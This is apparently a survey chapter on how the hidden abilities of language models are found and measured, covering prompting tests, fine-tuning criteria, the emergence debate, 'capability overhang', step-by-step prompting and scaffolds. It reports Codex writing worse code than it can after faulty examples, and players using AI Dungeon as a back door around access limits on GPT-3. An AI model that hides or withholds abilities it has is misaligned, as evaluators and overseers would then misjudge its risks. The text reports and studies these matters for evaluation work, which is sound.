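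A simple way to check whether a model can do a task is to fix the prompt and then try it on new questions. As nost concedes, if one prompt works on every variation of a task, the model must in some sense know how to do it. The Word in Context result partly passes this check, since Brockman's later prompt also beat chance, though by a smaller margin.

Even a result that holds up on new questions may show a different ability from the one the tester meant to measure. A user of the forum LessWrong reported that GPT-3 could often tell meaningful questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He changed the prompt to also allow "I don't know", added three worked examples, and reported every question he ran.

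GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. Both questions are odd but make sense. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether someone could put a tomato on top of their driver's license. When it gave a definite answer, it was right five times and wrong twice, and it dated a solar eclipse over Buffalo to both 7 and 8 April 2024. Davis concluded from a very small sample that GPT-3 did better than chance at telling sensible questions from nonsense but was not reliable. A better prompt might improve its performance, and his results don't rule that out. They do show that the first success was not good evidence for the ability its discoverer had claimed.

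It is also unclear whether a rare success counts as a capability if nobody can identify it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested this with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct, self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt. When they drew 100 attempts per problem and submitted only the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the score rose to 44.5%. When they used the unit tests to choose among the 100 attempts, the score was 77.5%. So on about a third of the problems, at least one attempt was correct, but choosing by the model's probabilities missed it.

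How useful such an ability is depends on how easily its results can be checked. Code is easy to check, because the user can run it. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right once in ten attempts. A user who can check every step will finish after about 50 attempts at single steps, on average. If the user can check only the final result, about one complete run in 100,000 will succeed. This is why the definition of a capability given at the start requires a feasible way of using the model. A correct answer that nobody can distinguish from 99 wrong ones is hardly usable, although it may become usable when someone builds a better checker.

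### Better evidence of absence

Varied prompts help, as the 100 styles illustrate. Where the developer allows it, testers can also look at the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, which are much more informative than a single wrong answer. If a question has one short correct answer, they can read its probability directly instead of estimating it from thousands of attempts.

Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Someone had asked about GPT-3 in the discussion *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, listing examples such as 11 giving 0 and 1101 giving 1. Gwern put spaces between the digits so that tokenisation would not hide them. GPT-3 mostly copied the previous line, and the probabilities of 0 and 1 stayed at about 50:50 however many examples he added.

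This is much stronger evidence than a run of wrong answers. If GPT-3 had learned even a little of the rule, the correct digit should have become slightly more likely as it saw more examples. Changing the temperature wouldn't have helped, because two equally likely tokens stay equally likely at every temperature.

The parity result is still evidence about only one way of asking. The prompt required an immediate answer, so GPT-3 had to do all the counting in one pass. Gwern himself added that it might manage parity if the prompt wrote out the steps, and other users soon tried that. One invented a notation for working through the digits in pairs, and GPT-3 nearly got it right, with occasional slips. Another had to explain how to calculate parity by counting the ones before GPT-3 could follow along somewhat confusedly. GPT-3's chance-level answers showed that it could not answer directly and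 had not learned the rule from examples, but not that it was unable to follow steps that users supplied.

Fine-tuning gives a model a more direct signal of what the tester wants than prompting does. nost compares it to putting food at the end of a maze, which gives a mouse a reason to show whether it can find the way. A prompted language model has no comparable reason to show what it can do. nost pointed out that BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, had matched GPT-3 on most of OpenAI's tests after fine-tuning, while GPT-3 had only seen examples in its prompt. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompted scores suggested, or most of its extra size had added very little. nost wrote that no amount of prompting could settle which was true. nost later added that a method for tuning prompts automatically, published in March 2021, had already brought GPT models level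 with BERT models of similar size.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues turned this reasoning into criteria for distinguishing a model that cannot do a task from one that can but doesn't. They count a model as capable of a task if prompting, changes to its internals, or fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used can get it to perform the task. They also count it as capable if it can do another task that requires the first. They say a model has an alignment problem if it gives a worse output than the user wants, but is capable of producing the better one and of telling which of the two the user wants.

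"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" tested whether Codex would write worse code than it could. Each prompt put three solved problems before a new one, and the solutions were either all correct or all contained a subtle error. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model wrote better code after correct examples, the paper concludes that it was capable of better code than it wrote after the faulty ones.

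They acknowledge that the unusual input may instead have confused the model, but think this is unlikely to matter much because public code is full of such bugs. They also assumed, without testing it, that light fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognise the instruction. The criteria are only sufficient conditions for being capable, so a model that meets none of them may still have the ability, and Gwern's asymmetry still holds under this definition.

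The hardest criterion to apply is that a technique must draw out an ability the model already has and not add a new one. With one attempt per problem, a GPT model with 12 billion weights solved none of the 164 problems, while the fine-tuned Codex model of the same size solved 28.8%. Most of that ability evidently came from the new training data and was not already in GPT. The training ran to 100 billion tokens, and a model that started from GPT's weights learned faster than one trained from scratch but ended up no better.

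If a model succeeds after fine-tuning, the tester can't tell whether it already had the capability or learned it from the examples, unless they also train a fresh network on the same examples. nost thinks the problem is minor in practice, because most of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from adjusting only a small subset of the weights, which mainly strengthens or weakens existing patterns.

Failure after fine-tuning is easier to interpret than failure after prompting. The model has been trained on examples of the task with feedback on its answers, so a badly worded prompt is no longer a good explanation. The failure could still come from too few examples, poor training settings, or training the model to answer at once when the task needs written steps. A tester can check for these problems by running the same procedure on a model that is known to have the ability but does not show it when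 prompted. If the procedure brings out the ability in that model but not in the model under test, the tester has much better evidence that the ability is absent than any number of failed prompts would provide.

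## What did researchers argue about unknown capabilities in 2021 and 2022?

By 2021, researchers were citing the surprises of GPT-3's first year as a reason for caution about putting such models into products. No one can list the harms a model might cause in advance without knowing everything it can do.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) made an early version of this argument in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report. They introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, and chose "foundation" partly to convey that such a model is unfinished.

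"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021) used "emergence" to mean that training produces a behaviour nobody explicitly built. Its main example was GPT-3's ability to take on a task from a description or a few examples in its prompt, which it said nobody had trained for or expected. That overstates the surprise a little, because Dario Amodei recalled seeing an earlier model pick up translation from five examples.

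The report considered this uncertainty alongside a second trend, that many products now depend on a few models and inherit their flaws. Bommasani and colleagues also pointed out that the effects of a foundation model are harder to judge than those of a specific system with specific users, because people could adapt the model to unforeseen uses. They wanted warning labels on research models that were not fit to deploy, and much stricter testing and auditing of models that affect people's lives.

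### Predictable in general, unpredictable in particular

Anthropic published the fullest statement of the argument, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, in February 2022. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) held that a developer can predict how well a larger model will perform overall, but not which specific things it will be able to do. The co-authors included Amodei and Tom Brown, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, so some of the people GPT-3's users had surprised were now explaining why larger models would also have unexpected capabilities.

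Developers can forecast a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in ordinary text. When they increase model size, training data and compute in the right proportions, the loss falls along a curve called a scaling law. The curve has roughly the form *L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *b* are constants. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by the same proportion, so a company can estimate before training how low a loss its budget will achieve.

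The company cannot tell from a low loss what the model can do on a particular task, because any one task makes up a tiny part of all text. Performance on that task can change quickly while the average loss changes smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day's weather.

Their first example was three-digit addition. GPT-3 versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. They gave two similar examples using other developers' models. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. The other was a set of Google models that write code. The share of their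 programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% as model size roughly doubled, from 68 billion weights to 138 billion.

None of these examples is a discovery made after release. Each compares different models, and OpenAI had measured GPT-3's addition and published the scores before any outside user had access. The examples show that a developer can't safely study a small model and assume a large one will have the same abilities and risks. Outsiders were badly placed to help, because the largest language models that anyone could freely download in early 2022 had 6, 11 and 20 billion weights. Without access to a company's model, they could not look for abilities that appear only at larger sizes.

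Ganguli and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, abrupt jumps in capability appeared in only a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They called this evidence anecdotal and did not count how often such jumps occurred.

In one of their own experiments, the researchers tested language models on recommending films, a task the models had not been trained for. They gave the models a person's age, gender, occupation and past film ratings, and asked how the person would rate another film from one to five. The typical error (root mean square) fell smoothly with model size, from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Random guessing gave 1.91, predicting each film's average rating gave 0.98, and the best specialised system gave 0.82. If the trend continued, a language model would need about 800 trillion weights to match that system, so the forecast was mainly a reason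 not to try. But a developer can make such a forecast only after thinking of the task.

Ganguli and colleagues argued that because people can type anything into a language model, an existing model may have abilities that stay unknown until someone happens to provide an input that calls for them. They added that even after training, a model's creators and users may not be aware of most of what it can do. "Most" is a guess, since nobody can count abilities that are still unknown. As evidence that abilities can stay unknown, they cited a computer game and an experiment of their own.

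### A fantasy game and a crime-prediction test

The makers of the game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs would get the model to discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that a product designed for one purpose still had the full range of GPT-3's capabilities. They described it as a back door to GPT-3, which OpenAI otherwise offered only to people it had selected.

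The Twitter thread they cited for this describes more limited access to GPT-3. In August 2020 Nick Walton, one of the game's makers, explained that when a player started a game with a custom prompt, GPT-2 wrote the first passage and GPT-3 wrote nearly everything after that (nickwalton00, 2020). He had set it up that way to prevent back-door access. The game also blocked some tokens, cut off some replies and used only about the last 1,000 tokens of text, around half of what GPT-3 could take in. Walton called it a poor test of GPT-3's general abilities. His warning also applies to the dispute over GPT-3's common sense, because Marcus and Davis had chosen their prompts by trying them in the game, and GPT-2 may have written some of the answers they saw.

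Players had therefore gained access to many of GPT-3's abilities, but not all of them. They had also learned more about the product's restrictions than about the model, since people with API access could already use the same abilities more directly. The case gives developers a reason to judge a product by everything the underlying model can do, not only by its intended use.

In the experiment, Ganguli and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict which defendants would commit another crime. They agreed with critics that nobody should use a language model for this, and chose it as a clear example of a harmful ability that a developer might not think to check. Their data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. A commercial tool called COMPAS had scored these people on their risk of committing another crime within two years, and the news organisation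 ProPublica had found its scores inaccurate and racially biased.

Each prompt showed 50 examples with the answers filled in, then gave a defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. The researchers took whichever word the model rated more probable, "Yes" or "No", as its prediction. They ran the test on Anthropic's own models, with and without the defendant's race in the prompt.

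The largest model, with 52 billion weights, was right 63% of the time when predicting whether defendants would reoffend, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Adding race to the prompt did not significantly change its accuracy, but it did change how the errors were distributed between Black and white defendants. The researchers measured this with the false-positive rate, which is the share, among people who did not reoffend, who had been predicted to. They divided the rate for Black defendants by the rate for white defendants, so equal rates would give a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.92 for COMPAS. For the largest language model, it was 1.5 without race in the prompt and 2.21 with it.

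By that measure, the model with race in the prompt was more biased than COMPAS, although it wrongly predicted reoffending less often for both groups. Its error rates were 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. The model's two rates give a ratio of about 2.4, so the published figures do not quite agree. Ganguli and colleagues also warned that the records contain measurement errors and that other definitions of fairness can give different results.

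The experiment shows that a general language model could nearly match a specialised tool at a task it wasn't built for. It is weaker evidence about discovery after release, because Anthropic's researchers chose the task and tested their own models rather than learning of the capability from users. The 50 examples also supplied some of the information, and the researchers thought the bias probably came partly from those examples and partly from pre-training.

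A tester who ran only the prompt without race would have reported that the model was less biased than COMPAS, but adding one word for the defendant's race reversed that result. In an earlier study, people with little or no experience of criminal justice made predictions from the same descriptions, and including race did not significantly change how accurate or fair their predictions were. A developer who relied on that study would have had no reason to test the prompt that included race.

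### Did abilities really jump?

Later in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues formally defined the abrupt jumps. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, an ability is emergent if models do no better than random guessing, even with examples in the prompt, until they reach a certain scale, and then do much better. This definition is narrower than the Stanford report's, which covered anything that training produces without explicit design. Wei also listed 137 examples, including word unscrambling, Swahili proverbs and college medicine.

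In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might be a mirage caused by how researchers score the tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the mechanism with a model whose underlying skill is *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, where *s* is its scale. Skill rises smoothly with scale, but if the test counts an answer as correct only when *z* passes a fixed threshold, the score stays at 0 and then jumps to 1.

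Addition has the same problem, because a sum with one wrong digit counts as completely wrong. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*⁴. Working backwards from GPT-3's scores gives the accuracy per digit that would have produced them.

| Size of GPT-3 model | Whole answers correct | Accuracy per digit that would produce this |
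| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 6 billion weights | Under 1% | Under 32% |
| 13 billion weights | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion weights | 80% | 95% |

This is only an illustration, because GPT-3 often writes several digits as one token and its errors are unlikely to be independent. Still, a developer who saw the right-hand column could have guessed that a larger model would soon add reliably, while one who saw only the middle column might have concluded that the smaller models could not add. The middle column matters to anyone who wants a correct sum, so a jump in it is a real change in the model's usefulness.

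Some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested copies of models saved at different points in training on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. They measured accuracy, the probability each model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. All three improved markedly only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. They proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of model size, as an ability that is present in models with lower loss but not in those with higher loss.

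Another criticism is that the evidence for jumps comes from a few well-known models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. That is good evidence against jumps in overall benchmark scores but weaker evidence about narrow skills, because the score on a benchmark that pools many kinds of question can rise smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly, as Ganguli and colleagues had argued about the loss.

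*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a third view, from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed jumps to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in the prompt. If they are right, a small model might fail such a test because it learns poorly from the examples, even if it has already learned much of what the task requires. Its score would then understate what it could do after fine-tuning.

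This dispute matters for forecasting the next model. Researchers on every side compared different models, or one model at different stages of training, on tests that already existed. Even if scores on all those tests changed smoothly, a finished model could still have abilities that nobody had written a test for.

### Where "capability overhang" came from

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of its 2022 paper, discussed Wei's list of 137 examples of emergence in his newsletter that November. In *Import AI 310*, Clark (2022) described a "Capability Overhang problem" and wrote that "today's models are far more capable than we think". He reasoned that researchers knew of the 137 examples only because people had built tests for them, so there were probably other abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

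The list records abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, all found with existing tests, so it makes Clark's conclusion plausible but doesn't establish it. If many of the tests people happened to write revealed an unexpected ability, some of the tests they didn't write would probably have done so too. The number of such tests is unknown. Researchers tend to write tests for things they suspect a model can do or would like it to do, so untested tasks may hold fewer surprises than tested ones.

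In 2020, the LessWrong post *Are we in an AI overhang?* used "overhang" differently, for a period in which people could already build a far more powerful system but had not realised it. Its author feared that GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and others to start projects 100 times larger within months. This unused potential lies in hardware and money, and using it requires training a new model. Clark meant potential inside models that already exist, which this account calls latent capability. The two meanings call for different precautions, because a limit on training larger models would address only the first.

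Clark applied the idea to GPT-4 in March 2023, a week after OpenAI launched it. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, Clark wrote that GPT-4, like GPT-3, had a capability overhang, and that neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea how far its abilities went. He wrote that people would discover this together over the following years, and concluded that nobody knew the full range of plausible misuses.

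Clark based his prediction on GPT-3, and he worked for one of OpenAI's competitors. "Have a clue" is also too strong, since OpenAI had tested GPT-4 before releasing it and knew a good deal about it. The narrower claim that OpenAI did not know the full extent of GPT-4's capabilities was almost certainly true, because no developer can try every use of a model. But it would be true even if only one trivial skill were undiscovered, so it doesn't show how large or dangerous the unknown part is.

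Clark was still using the phrase in 2025, when the title of *Import AI 438* included "Cyber capability overhang" (Clark, 2025). A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guessed that the gap had narrowed or stayed the same since GPT-4, because developers now use far more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This brings out abilities on tasks like those in the training. The commenter thought models might still do worse than they could on messier tasks, whose results are hard to check. To estimate the shortfall, the commenter suggested assuming that with better elicitation a model could do as well on these tasks as on the ones it trained on.

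### What the researchers wanted done

Ganguli and colleagues expected more organisations to build models, because predictable improvement makes the investment less risky, companies also want prestige, and researchers want models to study. About a year after GPT-3's announcement, developers in several countries had begun to announce models of similar size. The paper's five proposals were meant to make deployment safer under those conditions, not to stop companies from releasing models.

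Of the researchers' proposals, the one that most directly addressed unknown abilities was to build evaluation tools that search for them, for example by trying many different prompts. Fixed sets of questions measure only abilities that somebody has already thought of. Searching can also have a downside, because anyone can use a published method. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* claimed that people around AI Dungeon knew about step-by-step prompting for a few years before it became widely known. Once it was widely known, developers trained models to work that way, which made them significantly more capable. Another commenter questioned whether the delay had slowed progress as much as this account implied.

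They also wanted developers to do more red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave before others do. They recommended long conversations with a model as well as fixed tests, prizes for outsiders who find repeatable ways to break it, automated attacks, and a plan for updating the model in response to what testers find. Most of this can continue after release, but updating a model helps only if the developer still controls the copies people use. OpenAI published its own account of misuse the next month, and in June 2022 it and two other developers recommended practices for deployment.

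The paper proposed that governments give academics cheap or free computing power so that more people could look for unknown capabilities. GPT-3 and similar models had cost roughly $1 million to $10 million to train, far less than large physics projects such as the $5 billion Large Hadron Collider. The researchers acknowledged that safe development could be harder to coordinate if more organisations had powerful computers. But they thought the added risk was small because the number of companies was already growing and academics had less reason to sell their models.

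Some researchers called for a systematic study of how often abrupt jumps in capability happen, on what kinds of task, and whether any measurement gives early warning of them. They hoped that reverse-engineering the calculations inside a model might help explain the jumps.

Their last proposal was about who decides whether to deploy. A company could create an oversight body with the power to criticise it publicly, or put representatives of universities and civil society on its board. Companies could agree on good practice among themselves and then ask others to comment on it, and governments could turn the results into standards and laws. They argued that governments should also monitor what deployed systems can do and support independent auditors. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for stricter auditing six months earlier, but in early 2022 auditors still had no accepted standard to apply.

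## How much can a released model gain without being retrained?

By 2022, GPT-3's users had found several abilities that OpenAI had not reported, but nobody had measured how much a finished model could gain from better use. The first large measurements came from step-by-step prompting. Some users had tried this on GPT-3 in 2020 and thought it helped, but they had not scored it on a full set of questions.

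### What step-by-step prompting added

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight examples for a few-shot prompt and included the working in each answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3, and the problem is to find how many he has now. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while the new version starts with the working: two cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria had after starting with 23, using 20 and buying 6 more. It answered 27 when given the ordinary example, but when given the worked example it wrote out the steps and reached the correct answer, 9.

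They tested models of several sizes on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems.

| Model | Correct with ordinary examples | Correct with worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, 350 million weights | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT, 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

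The worked examples tripled the score of the largest GPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, without any further training. The smallest models did worse with them, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The gain also depended on the task. The largest model's score rose from 33.8% to 91.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, but fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on one-step problems and from 79.5% to 73.5% on a test of everyday knowledge.

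To find out why showing the working helps, the researchers tried three altered prompts on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights. LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, and 14.3% when they also showed the working. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, which gave it more computation but no intermediate results. It scored 6.1% when it gave the working after the answer, and 5.4% when it wrote only an equation. So the gain came from writing out the reasoning in words before answering.

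On some tasks it mattered who wrote the examples. Three co-authors each wrote a set, and on GSM8K all three sets more than doubled LaMDA's score. The results differed much more on a puzzle that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. Accuracy was 99.6% with one author's examples, 71.4% with another's, and 50% with ordinary examples. The team also tried to get models to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors tried their best but could not write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. A test team of only the first two would have reported that the models could not reverse a list.

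Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, improved a model's scores without giving it any examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, then gave that text back to it with a phrase asking for the final answer. On MultiArith, the model got 17.7% of the problems right without the added sentence and 78.7% with it. Its score on GSM8K went up from 10.4% to 40.7%. When the prompt held eight ordinary examples instead, the same model reached only 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K. The added sentence also helped outside arithmetic, raising accuracy from 0.2% to 57.6% on a task that involved joining the last letters of four words.

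They compared 16 such additions on MultiArith, including the sentence that Reynolds and McDonell had proposed in 2021 and never scored.

| Text added after the question | Correct on MultiArith |
| --- | --- |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. (Reynolds and McDonell) | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
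| Nothing | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

Most of the gain was therefore available to anyone who had tried Reynolds and McDonell's sentence on a full benchmark. Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better sentences automatically. Within six months, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) described a method. Researchers collected reasoning that the model had written, discarded cases with wrong answers, and ran an automatic search for the opening that made the remaining text most probable. The opening it found began "Let's work this out in a step by step way". It raised accuracy to 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K, a small improvement on a sentence that people had written.

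Some of these gains come partly from how the baseline was measured. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning, Kojima and colleagues first found that the step-by-step prompt raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. The rise disappeared when they changed the phrase that asked for the answer, with the plain prompt scoring 54.3% and the step-by-step prompt 52.3%. The gain on MultiArith held up, because the same change raised the plain score only from 17.7% to 22.7%.

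The jump from about 18% to 79% was also measured on a later model than the GPT-3 that OpenAI opened to users in June 2020. Both teams' main GPT model was text-davinci-002, a 2022 version that OpenAI had fine-tuned on data up to June 2021. That training may have supplied some of the ability. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 models and found that the sentence helped them too, with larger gains in larger models, so some of the gain was already possible in 2020.

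### Turning gains into training compute

Raw benchmark scores can't be used to compare how much different enhancements matter, because a 30-point gain on one benchmark may be harder to achieve than a 60-point gain on another. Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which puts enhancements on one scale. PaLM's results on GSM8K are a worked example.

1. The version with 62 billion weights, trained with compute *C*, scored *p* = 9.6% with ordinary examples.
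2. The same version scored *p\** = 29.9% with worked examples.
3. *C′* is the training compute at which PaLM would reach 29.9% with ordinary examples. Google trained every size of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, so compute rises in proportion to the number of weights, and the 540-billion version took 540/62, or about 8.7, times *C*. It scored only 17.9%, so *C′* must be more than 8.7 times *C*.
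4. The gain, *C′*/*C*, is therefore more than 8.7, which Davidson and colleagues round to 9.

This gives only a lower bound. An exact figure requires guessing how the score would have kept rising. If every further 8.7-fold increase in compute added another 8.3 points, PaLM would have needed about 200 times *C* to reach 29.9%. Davidson and colleagues used similar straight-line guesses in a few other cases. One gave a multiple of 1.2 million, for a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned on scientific papers and that submitted the answer it gave most often. They thought some of these figures were implausibly high.

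Even the lower bound of 9 is probably too high. Google had trained the 540-billion-parameter model on too little text for its size, and better training would have raised its score and made the gain from the prompt look smaller. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different set of models, they got much smaller gains. A large gain can also reflect a benchmark on which extra training barely helps, rather than a powerful enhancement.

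They sorted enhancements into five kinds. Each row below gives one example, its extra training as a share of pre-training compute, and its running cost as a multiple of ordinary use.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Running cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Toolformer, a small model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
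| Prompting | Step-by-step working | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that tries several actions at each step and follows up the promising ones | Over 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model that rates 100 answers | Over 26 on maths word problems | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | Over 22 on programming problems | About 0.04% | 1 |

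The method in the fourth row takes computation both to train a verifier and to answer each question. Researchers had a GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems, then fine-tuned a copy of the model, the verifier, to predict which were correct. At about 200 tokens per solution, the verifier read 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion in GPT-3's pre-training. In use, the model writes 100 answers to a question, the verifier rates each one, and the software submits the highest-rated. A 6-billion-weight model with a verifier beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-weight model without one. Codex often wrote a correct program among 100 attempts but could not pick it out, which is the problem a verifier solves.

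In their summary, Davidson and colleagues estimate that some enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while using less than 1% of the original training compute. That 1% covers only a single round of extra training. It excludes the compute needed to run the enhanced model, which reached 200 times ordinary use for the verifier. This matters a great deal to a company with millions of users but very little to one person who needs a single good answer. The 1% also excludes labour. People had to label 800,000 reasoning steps for one improved verifier, which is over 1,000 hours of work at five seconds a label. Not all the enhancements stay under 1%, since fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers took about 10% of its pre-training compute.

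Davidson and colleagues also based their estimates entirely on other people's experiments, and they point out that inventors may choose benchmarks that favor their method. In two of the 13 estimates, the compared models differed in design or training data as well as compute. The researchers have little confidence in any single figure and more in the overall picture, which seems fair.

Two enhancements with gains of 5 each are unlikely to give a combined gain of 25, because both may fix the same mistakes. For example, DeepMind added six improvements one after another to a billion-weight version of AlphaCode, its programming model. The success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six lowered the score slightly when they were added.

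### What better software around a model adds

Scaffolds are hard to put on this scale because a bare model cannot browse the web or run code, but researchers can still compare agents on the same tasks. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which four agents built from language models attempted tasks such as searching a computer's files for a password or creating a Bitcoin wallet. The agents generally completed the easiest tasks but none of the hardest, so the scaffolds of the time could not make up for everything the models lacked.

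In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, compared how much agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved from METR's own work on prompts, tools and other software around the models, and from OpenAI's further training of the models after their main training run. OpenAI's training added far more, even though METR put a lot of effort into its software. This suggests that outsiders who can change only the software may reach only a small part of what a model could do after more training. The developer of a hosted model decides whether anyone can train it further, but other people can train an open-weight model themselves, as they did when they fine-tuned BLOOM and OPT on instructions.

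Eli and Joel, who worked with SaferAI on risk assessment, tried to forecast how large gains after training will become. They published the forecast as background for experiments they had not yet run, and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork, so it should carry little weight as evidence. Readers raised two points that any such forecast has to account for. First, developers can test a new scaffold without waiting for a new model to finish training, so a system that improves its own scaffold could go through many rounds quickly. Second, models can use specialised software. A language model that can query AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, may be more useful to a biologist than either program alone.

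A more recent result suggests that scaffolds can now add a lot. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a system that scored 72.9% on puzzles that the organisers keep off the web. The best single models on the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54.2% and 54.0%. Land, an independent researcher, built the final system in December 2025 from models that OpenAI and Google had already released, without training any himself.

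Land's system makes up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle. Some attempts treat the grids as text, some treat them as images, and some write a program to carry out the rule. Land reasoned that on a puzzle the leading models usually get wrong, the most common answer is probably wrong too, so the system needs many different ideas and a good way to choose among them. Three copies of a judging model each read the full working of all the attempts together and name a first and second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, and the two grids with the most points become the system's two permitted guesses. On the public puzzles, the judges' choices solved seven more cases than a simple vote among the attempts would have, and judging made up 13% of the total cost.

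The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified the 72.9%, but Land's paper has not been peer reviewed. The system cost $38.99 per puzzle, and part of the gain came from paying for more attempts. The extra 18.7 points are a gain that one person could get within months by combining released models from different companies, rather than a gain for any one model. That is closer to what a developer has to worry about. The system still could not solve some puzzles, including one on which all 29 attempts failed.

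Sometimes people have to change how they work with a model to gain more from it. In the first of the two medical trials that Lin describes, doctors using GPT-4 did not benefit from most of what it could do alone. In the second, the doctor and the model first assessed each case separately, and the doctors gained more from the model. The two trials may have differed in other ways, such as in who took part, so the new workflow may not account for the whole improvement. Testing the model alone would not have suggested this workflow.

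### Is there less left to find?

Some researchers think that late discoveries will become smaller because developers now do much of this work before release. For example, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning writes out its working without being asked. Asking a model to do this added 61 points on MultiArith in 2022, but newer models trained this way already do it when they are released.

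In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) tested how much eight prompting techniques still improve accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, using the same questions and marking rule for each technique. Five kinds of step-by-step prompt raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points on eight model set-ups that did no reasoning of their own, and the differences between the five were too small to matter. On four set-ups trained to reason, none of these prompts changed accuracy by more than about half a point. A more elaborate technique, in which the model first writes itself a background document, made answers worse.

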